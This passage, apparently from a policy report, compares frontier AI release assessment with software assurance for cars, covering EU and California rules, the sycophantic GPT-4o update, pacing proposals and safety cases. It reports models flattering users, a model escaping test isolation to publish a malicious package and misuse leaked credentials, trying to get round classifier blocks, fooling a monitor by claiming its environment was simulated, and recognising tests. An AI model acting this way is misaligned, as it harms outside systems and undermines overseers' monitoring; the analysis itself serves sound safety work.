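None of these records shows whether frequent updates make cars safer than occasional ones. A maker that releases every month has more chances to introduce a fault than one that releases every year, but it can also correct faults sooner. In the Volvo recall, one over-the-air update disabled the brakes and another restored them. Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't answer the question either, because Waymo might have achieved the same crash rate with half as many releases.

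Makers could investigate an update's effects with little extra work, because a staged rollout already divides the fleet into cars that have the update and cars that don't. If they chose the early group at random, any later difference between the groups would probably come from the software. A maker with 200,000 cars could update half immediately and the other half a month later. If one car in 1,000 normally broke down each month, the maker would expect about 100 breakdowns in each half during that month. A rise to 150 in the updated half would be very unlikely by chance.

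Injuries would usually be too rare for such a trial to detect a difference, and the maker would have to repeat it on many updates to learn about release frequency in general. The maker also couldn't ethically hold back a security patch or a brake repair, so the results would apply only to routine updates.

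## How frontier AI models are released and assessed

No authority in the United States or the EU has to approve a frontier model before its release. Developers assess their own models, following their own policies and a few recent laws. Most of the evidence about these assessments comes from the developers' documents, which are good evidence of what the companies promise but weaker evidence of how carefully they carry out the assessments.

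### What changes, and how often

The largest change is a new base model, which the developer produces by training on a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training. The developer can then train the same base model further, as often as it likes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then generates its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI had released five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o in just under a year.

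Other changes don't alter the trained model itself. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens requests or answers, and a developer can make it stricter or looser. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and someone can edit it in minutes. Tool access lets the model search the web, run code or send messages. These changes take little effort, but they aren't necessarily minor. A model that can explain how to break into a computer becomes more dangerous once it has a connection to one.

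Developers also use their models internally before releasing them, often to write code or help with research on the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits, points out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. An assessment that starts at public release comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

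Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It isn't clear from the names how many of the four came from a new training run rather than further training of an existing model, which matters a good deal for how far an earlier assessment still applies.

### Which changes require a new assessment

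The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is formally voluntary, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

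The Code sets out two levels of assessment. Developers run lighter evaluations, which can be automatic, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. A trigger might be a certain amount of training computation, a stage of development or a wider group of users. A full assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether the total is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't. Developers must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, and they describe the results in a model report for the EU's AI Office.

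After release, the developer must update the report if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the reason is a deliberate change by the developer, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so the Code permits something close to incremental certification.

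Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but they can skip them if a new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code. This judgement rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models may also be exempt from the public summaries that the Code sometimes requires. This would help a company that wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has just assessed.

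California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a simpler trigger. A developer must publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model by the time it releases the model. The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes its general approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

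Large developers must also publish a safety framework under SB 53, and many already had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which specify when or how often they evaluate their models. The policies mostly depend on capability thresholds, such as a model being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development for those that reach its Critical threshold.

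The policy versions that METR compared have different triggers. OpenAI's policy covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Google DeepMind assesses the first public release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Suppose a developer lets an already assessed model run code on customers' servers, without further training. Under the EU Code, new tools can require a full assessment. OpenAI's policy also covers significant changes in how people can use a model, if those changes make the earlier analysis inapplicable. SB 53 is less clear on this case, because the developer has changed what the model can reach but arguably hasn't modified the model.

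Under all these texts, the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, much as a carmaker decides whether an update affects a type approval. No regulator agrees to the changes beforehand, whereas the FDA does so through a predetermined change control plan.

### Reports that follow the calendar

Some obligations depend on the date, whether or not the developer has released anything.

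| Source of the rule | Tied to a release or change | At intervals |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment before release, and again if a change undermines it | Updated report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions; review of the safety framework at least every 12 months |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Summary for the state of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
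| Anthropic's own policy, as rewritten in February 2026 | System card for a new model | Risk report every three to six months |

A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, while a risk report covers the company's overall risk, including from models that only its staff can use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, notes that California and New York already require system cards and proposes that Congress require regular risk reports as well.

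A company that kept up Google's autumn pace would release about seven models between quarterly reports, so interval reports cannot replace assessing each release. They are more useful for catching developments that no single release would reveal, such as growing internal use or the combined effect of several small changes.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at intervals, and to review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This is the same idea as the machine-readable claims in a delivery pipeline. The approach is still a proposal,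 and the two highest of the paper's four levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

### New and inherited evidence in a system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, describes new evidence, including tests of hacking ability, and safeguards carried over from earlier models. There was no definitive proof that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI couldn't rule this out, so it applied the corresponding safeguards for the first time.

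For biology, as with other recent models, the company assumed that the model was at the High level and used the safeguards it had already built for the GPT-5 family. The reasoning is that once a developer assumes a model is dangerous, a small gain in the model's knowledge doesn't change which safeguards are needed. The developer must still show that the model hasn't reached the Critical level and that the old safeguards work on it.

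Anthropic argued instead that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, had changed too little from Claude Opus 4 to need a full assessment. Its policy at the time required one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated further training, and Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition. It ran automatic tests anyway and kept the earlier model's protections. Both arguments depend on how far test results for one model apply to the next, which the following section discusses.

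### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a second, much longer account on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the first one thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

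The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

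Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check. Automatic evaluations measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experts spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one.

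None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

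Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good evaluation scores and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model. It released the update, and a week later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used, in part, to train the model. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well on such a test.

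OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April, and staff watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI recognised the fault far sooner than Volvo did with its brakes, probably because hundreds of millions of people could see the flattery. This was still too late to limit exposure, because the update had reached everyone by the second day. Restoring the old model could not undo any decisions people had already made on the updated model's advice.

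OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

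OpenAI's unusually frank account is good evidence of how a release process can fail, but much weaker evidence that the new process works. To judge that, we would need to know how many later updates the company has held back on these grounds. The episode also shows a problem with the triggers described above, because they depend on the developer recognising a material change, and OpenAI thought this one was minor.

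### Amodei's proposals for testing and delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a general pause but argues that developers need to slow down. Lifland (2026), a researcher at the AI Futures Project, quotes the main provisions and responds to them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

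Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, much earlier than rules triggered by public release would require. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company and check that its safety practices operate as described. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

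The proposal on delay concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It could still release the model to the public during that time.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself as an experiment, with a 14-day wait. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

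Several critics think the delays are too short. Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each delay would postpone two milestones.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so waits of 14 days each would add up to 84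 days.

Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because risk assessment isn't yet advanced enough to establish whether a given model is too dangerous. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power would be easier to measure than safety, but limiting it would also slow harmless work.

Outside testing also needs someone to enforce it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made this objection to Amodei's first essay, published in September, which compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly answers the objection by asking for legal powers, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

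A legal requirement for evaluation can be weak if the assessors are slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Under that proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If evaluations took six weeks and the deadline was three weeks, every model could be released before CAISI had finished. The power to block releases that Amodei proposes would prevent this, but models would then have to wait their turn for evaluation.

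David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't. He argued that the costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A size threshold would address much of this objection. Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). But a threshold could exempt smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which worry safety advocates.

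## Whether these methods fit frontier AI

The methods for assuring frequently updated software depend on six conditions. The safety requirements must be possible to state and fairly stable. Engineers must be able to bound the effects of a change and regenerate the evidence quickly. Old tests must remain informative. The maker must be able to detect a bad release and reverse it before it does serious harm, and an independent reviewer must be able to keep up with the releases. Frontier AI developers can meet most of these conditions for the programs around a model, but few for the model itself.

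### A safety case with four claims

Suppose a company offers a model as a hosted service, running it only on the company's own servers. Its safety case claims that outsiders can't use the service to carry out serious cyberattacks. Four claims support this conclusion, with figures invented here for illustration. The first is that the model lacks the skill for the worst attacks. The second and third are that, for lesser attacks, the model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests and a safety classifier blocks at least 99% of the harmful answers that remain. At most one harmful request in 2,000 then gets a useful answer (5% × 1%). The fourth claim, that the model behaves in use as it did in testing, links the test results to real use.

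The company first retrains only the classifier, which had been blocking too many harmless questions from security staff. It then keeps the retrained classifier and replaces the model with one from a new training run.

| Claim | After the classifier update | After the new training run |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into a well-defended network | Survives | Needs new tests |
| The model refuses 95% of harmful requests | Survives | Needs new tests |
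| The classifier blocks 99% of the remaining harmful answers | Needs new tests, which take minutes | Needs new tests on the new model's answers |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Survives if a block ends the conversation | Needs new evidence, which is hard to get |

The first two claims still hold after the classifier update because testers measured the model with the classifier switched off. A delivery pipeline can re-establish the third claim by running the old model's stored answers through the new classifier.

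The fourth claim holds only if the two components are properly separate. Some classifiers block a step, send the model the reason, and let it continue, so a change to the classifier can change what the model does next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that when it reran part of an incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5 with such a classifier on, the model often tried similar actions to get round the blocks.

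All four claims need new evidence after the new training run. This includes the claim about the classifier, even though the classifier hasn't changed, because its test results show how well it recognised the old model's answers. A modular argument limits the effect of the first change to one or two claims, but it doesn't limit the effect of the new training run.

### Stating the requirements

Some requirements for frontier AI are easy to state and unlikely to change. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives an example as precise as a safety integrity level, in which the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.

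Turning such a target into something a tester can check is much harder. Engineers can calculate how quickly a pressure vessel's valve must open from the vessel's strength, but nobody can similarly calculate how many harmful requests a model may answer before the yearly risk exceeds one in ten million. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists setting such derived requirements among the biggest challenges for AI safety cases, partly because frontier AI has no established standards to derive them from.

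The list of hazards also keeps growing. SafeScrum could give safety requirements their own backlog because they changed less than the functional ones. In a frontier model, a new ability may be a new hazard, so the safety requirements change along with the functional ones. Researchers disagree about which harms to include. Feakins and colleagues point out that some definitions cover only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update could have passed a safety case with that scope.

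GovAI suggests that developers may need to narrow the scope of their safety cases, for example by writing them for particular applications instead of a general release. This is probably the best answer. A model that only sorts a hospital's incoming letters has a stated purpose, and engineers could list its hazards with some confidence. But developers earn much of their money from general-purpose services. For those, they can write requirements for known dangers, but they have little basis for claiming the list is complete.

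### Bounding the effects of a change

A hosted model is more stable between updates than its varied answers suggest. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers freeze a model before release, so it learns nothing from its conversations and an evaluation stays valid until the next update. If a model kept learning in use, an evaluation could become invalid between updates. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought frontier models that learn this way were still some way off.

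GovAI's sketch of a safety case would also allow some updates. It includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompts and tools, and for further training that uses about a tenth as much computation as pre-training. Once the model exceeds the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Like a fixed time limit for the valve, the margin stops small changes from adding up unnoticed.

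But the amount of computation is a poor measure of a change's effect, just as the number of lines of code was for the braking system. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained partly on impossible tasks, for which it earned a reward only if it accepted failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, but the difference was no larger than those seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release.

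Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. It later compared the released model with a version trained on a wider set of such exercises. A grader scored both for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should have stopped it. The released model averaged 4.1 and the other version 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst.

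Engineers can't partition a model the way they partition a car's processor. Oxford AIGI points out that further training changes the same numerical weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. Training aimed at one behaviour can therefore alter any other.

Instead of limiting the training, developers could measure how far a new version's behaviour had moved from that of the assessed version, and reassess it if the difference was too large. Oxford AIGI proposes such limits for models that learn in use but says they are not fully developed. The limits would also need sensitive tests, because the two versions of Mythos 5 looked much alike on the tests Anthropic had at the time. Developers can therefore bound a change to a classifier or a tool permission, but they can't yet reliably bound the changes caused by further training.

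### Regenerating the evidence

AI developers have an advantage over carmakers because they can put thousands of questions to a new model overnight, without needing a test track or good weather. If a safety claim is about how a model answers questions, a pipeline can regenerate most of the evidence for that claim.

Other claims are about what people can do with a model's help, and testing those takes much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use frontier models with no safety classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the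 group without it.

The trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared 237 days later, on 18 February 2026. The models changed during the trial, with GPT-5 arriving on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. A company that kept up Google DeepMind's autumn pace of four models in seven weeks would release about 19 models in 237 days.

The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect from those models therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate effect is still plausible.

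A quick computer-based test can't simply replace such a trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies measured different skills, so both results may be right, but they would lead a developer to quite different safety claims.

Developers could run an occasional human trial and use quick tests to decide whether later models differ enough to need another. This is sensible, but they would need several trials, on models of different ability, to learn how much a higher test score changes what people can do in a laboratory. Until then, developers can reasonably assume that a model is dangerous and rely on its safeguards, as OpenAI has done for biology, because safeguards are much quicker to test.

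### Old tests and test recognition

Tests of AI models can go out of date in months, whereas a test of whether a valve opens within two seconds will mean the same thing in ten years. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

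ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but if the first claim in the example, about what the model can't do, had rested on a test that models mastered this quickly, the results would have supported the claim in March and refuted it by November. Scores near zero would have given little warning, because they don't show how close a model is to succeeding.

Old tests are still useful for finding where a new model is worse than the previous one. If the new model refuses fewer of the same harmful requests, its developer has a clear reason to hold it back. A test is also useful if it refutes a claim. But once models score close to 100% on a test, it can't distinguish the next model from the last one, so developers keep needing harder tests.

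Test recognition is a less familiar problem. A model may behave differently if something about the task resembles a test, whereas a valve opens the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

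These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it. Evidence on whether this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference in how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. It also cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some cases when researchers suppressed its tendency to mention that it was in a test.

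Reading a model's output isn't enough to tell whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with publicly available weights. In all six, internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of this. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to leave a marker when it recognises a test, so researchers can check their methods for detecting unstated recognition against the marker.

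Developers can also make tests more like real use. Li and colleagues examined a method that deletes the last reply in a real conversation and has the new model write another. They found that traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test. The method is also hard to use for agents, which are models that take actions such as running code, because repeating a real task could affect real systems.

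Classifiers are easier to test realistically than models, because testers can replay recorded traffic to give a classifier exactly the input it receives in use. For models, Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable it is as a test. Assessors would then at least know which evidence to discount, though not by how much.

### Detecting and reversing a bad release

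A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a car's software. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all users in about a day, while some drivers still lack recall updates years after the recall. The company can also turn off a tool or tighten a classifier without waiting for a new model.

Developers can't do this with downloadable models. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer can't replace them or see how people use them. Users can train the model further to weaken its refusals, and they don't have to run the classifier. If the company in the example published its model's weights, it could no longer rely on the second and third claims. The claim about skill would also have to hold after any further training other people might do. Hosting the model for several months first would help the developer find faults, but if it found more after publication, it couldn't fix them in the copies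 people already had.

Even for hosted models, a plan to reverse a bad release doesn't help if the harm comes earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September, the company added a fourth incident. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

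In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic regularly runs such tests before release, so the assessment exposed outsiders to a danger it was supposed to find.

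Detection was slow too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of others, and the company didn't find an incident from January until August. By comparison, Volvo's engineers reproduced their brake fault in less than seven weeks. Anthropic's alignment audits before release hadn't indicated misbehaviour this severe. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness were also to blame.

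In a separate incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This wasn't due to a faulty setup, as AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

Blocking dangerous actions before they happen is a better defence than reversing a release afterwards. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the records of the three main incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with its model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and the classifier for its coding agent would have prevented harm in two. But a monitor that reviews actions afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning,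 the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

These results give limited support for separate safeguards. The company already knew what had happened when it ran the comparison, and it doesn't use its classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would block too much of the test. Developers therefore still need to isolate the test environment properly.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, which helps outside reviewers. GovAI considers this a reason to use safety cases, since a regulator would have few to read and the companies could afford to write them.

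The amount of material in each review is a bigger problem than the number of companies. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one transcript a minute, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read the 9.2 million. Reviewers therefore have to use AI, and a monitor that accepts a model's excuses could mislead them as well as the developer.

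Anthropic has also given the evaluation group METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. At the autumn pace, a company would release four or five models in that time. A routine review of a release could be much shorter than an incident investigation. But if investigating seven test runs takes eight weeks, a thorough independent assessment of a new model is unlikely to be finished in two weeks.

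Reviewers could concentrate on new training runs and check only a sample of smaller changes. They could also plant known incidents among the transcripts to measure how reliable their AI tools are, and avoid using a model from the company under review. These steps would probably let them keep up with classifier updates. New models must either wait for release or get a shallow review, unless the reviewers have enough staff to assess several at once.

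### Why driverless cars are different

Continuous assurance can be used with neural networks. Driverless cars, like frontier AI, use neural networks that engineers retrain, and Waymo assesses its safety-relevant updates against fixed criteria. This is the strongest reason to think that frontier developers could do something similar.

Waymo has two advantages that don't come from its network design. First, its task is bounded. A car has to reach its destination without hitting anyone, on roads the company chooses, and it can stay off the freeway if something goes wrong there. Second, close passes and hard braking are frequent enough that they can reveal a bad version within days, whereas fatal crashes are too rare to judge a single version by.

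Some uses of frontier models could come close to this. A coding agent that works only inside one company's test system has a fairly bounded task and also produces minor events. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. At the same rate, a service with a million agent sessions a day would produce about 250 such events daily, and a 50% increase after an update would be obvious within a day.

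Developers don't yet know whether such events predict serious ones. Anthropic looked at milder forms of biased reasoning in training and couldn't tell how closely they related to what Mythos 5 did on PyPI. Waymo has a similar problem connecting close passes with crashes, but it has crash data from millions of miles of driving to help solve it.

The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse. A person planning a biological attack may ask a series of ordinary questions, so there may be no frequent minor events to count.

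### The dispute over AI safety cases

GovAI argues that safety cases suit frontier AI because they don't require regulators to specify the right methods in advance, which is hard when the technology changes quickly. Writing down the argument also exposes gaps in it and makes it easier to see what follows when a piece of evidence fails. GovAI acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners in other industries consider them effective.

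UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* similarly proposes starting with sketches, which set out the argument and evidence that a future safety method would need. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, suggest practical uses for a safety case that grows during development. For example, after someone publishes a way round a model's safeguards, the response team could check whether the safety case already covers it. They also say that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI.

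One difficulty is that the most practical safety argument is temporary. Developers can now argue that a model is incapable of causing great harm, but GovAI expects this argument to stop working as models become more capable. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper in this debate, rated many possible arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would apply to more powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

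Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and much of the prestige of the safety case but left out most of the engineering. Engineers justify calling an aircraft safe by pointing to design decisions, made throughout development, that reduced particular hazards, and not merely to the fact that it didn't crash in tests. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made at the point of release, that testers have found nothing bad enough to prevent it.

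According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases need evidence from the model's whole lifecycle, a consistent hazard analysis, derived safety requirements and industry standards. They think some existing tools could transfer to AI, including hazard logs, which track each hazard and the action taken on it, and the British principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. They expect formal mathematical methods to be hard to apply to systems this complex.

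Their own example deals with two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and one that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is better than a list of test results. But the example relies on published research into various techniques rather than an assessment of a particular model, so it doesn't show whether the controls would be sufficient.

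The criticism is also a little unfair to GovAI, whose paper recommends starting the safety case during development and updating it after release. But the Mythos 5 decision shows why the criticism matters. Anthropic removed training exercises that might have made the model safer, partly because employees preferred the result. A hazard log kept from the start of training would have required someone to record which hazard those exercises addressed and why the model no longer needed them.

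That might not have changed the decision, because the tests then available showed little difference. Better records help people notice the right question, but people still need a test that can answer it. Both sides are therefore partly right. Developers could adopt much more of ordinary safety engineering now, but that still wouldn't give them a convincing argument that a very capable model is safe.

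### Three degrees of transfer

Some methods apply to frontier AI with little change because they concern how people work and don't require understanding how a neural network reaches its answers. Developers can keep a hazard log, put safety specialists in the training team from the start, and record why they didn't reassess a claim. They can label every test result with the exact model, prompt, tools and classifier it describes, and let the result expire when any of these changes. For hosted models, they can also release updates in stages.

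Other methods fit only the parts around the model: classifiers, system prompts, tool permissions and the isolated environments in which agents work. For these parts, engineers can use change impact analysis, keep unaffected evidence and automate most of the retesting. A regulator could also approve a predetermined change control plan for a classifier. The plan might let the developer retrain the classifier at any time, provided each new version blocked all of 300 harmful answers the developer had never seen. By the 3/n rule used for crash rates, passing once would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the classifier misses less than about 1% of such answers. As with the brain-scan software, the plan would have to limit the number of attempts. The assurance would also lapse when the developer changed the model, because the new model's answers might be different.

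Incremental certification relies on several steps that engineers can't carry out on the model itself. They can't derive a permitted error rate from a physical limit, separate one behaviour from the others, or show that an earlier verdict still holds after further training. They also can't reliably show that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. After a new training run, a developer can reuse its test programs, its records and the outline of its argument, but it has to establish the claims about the model again.
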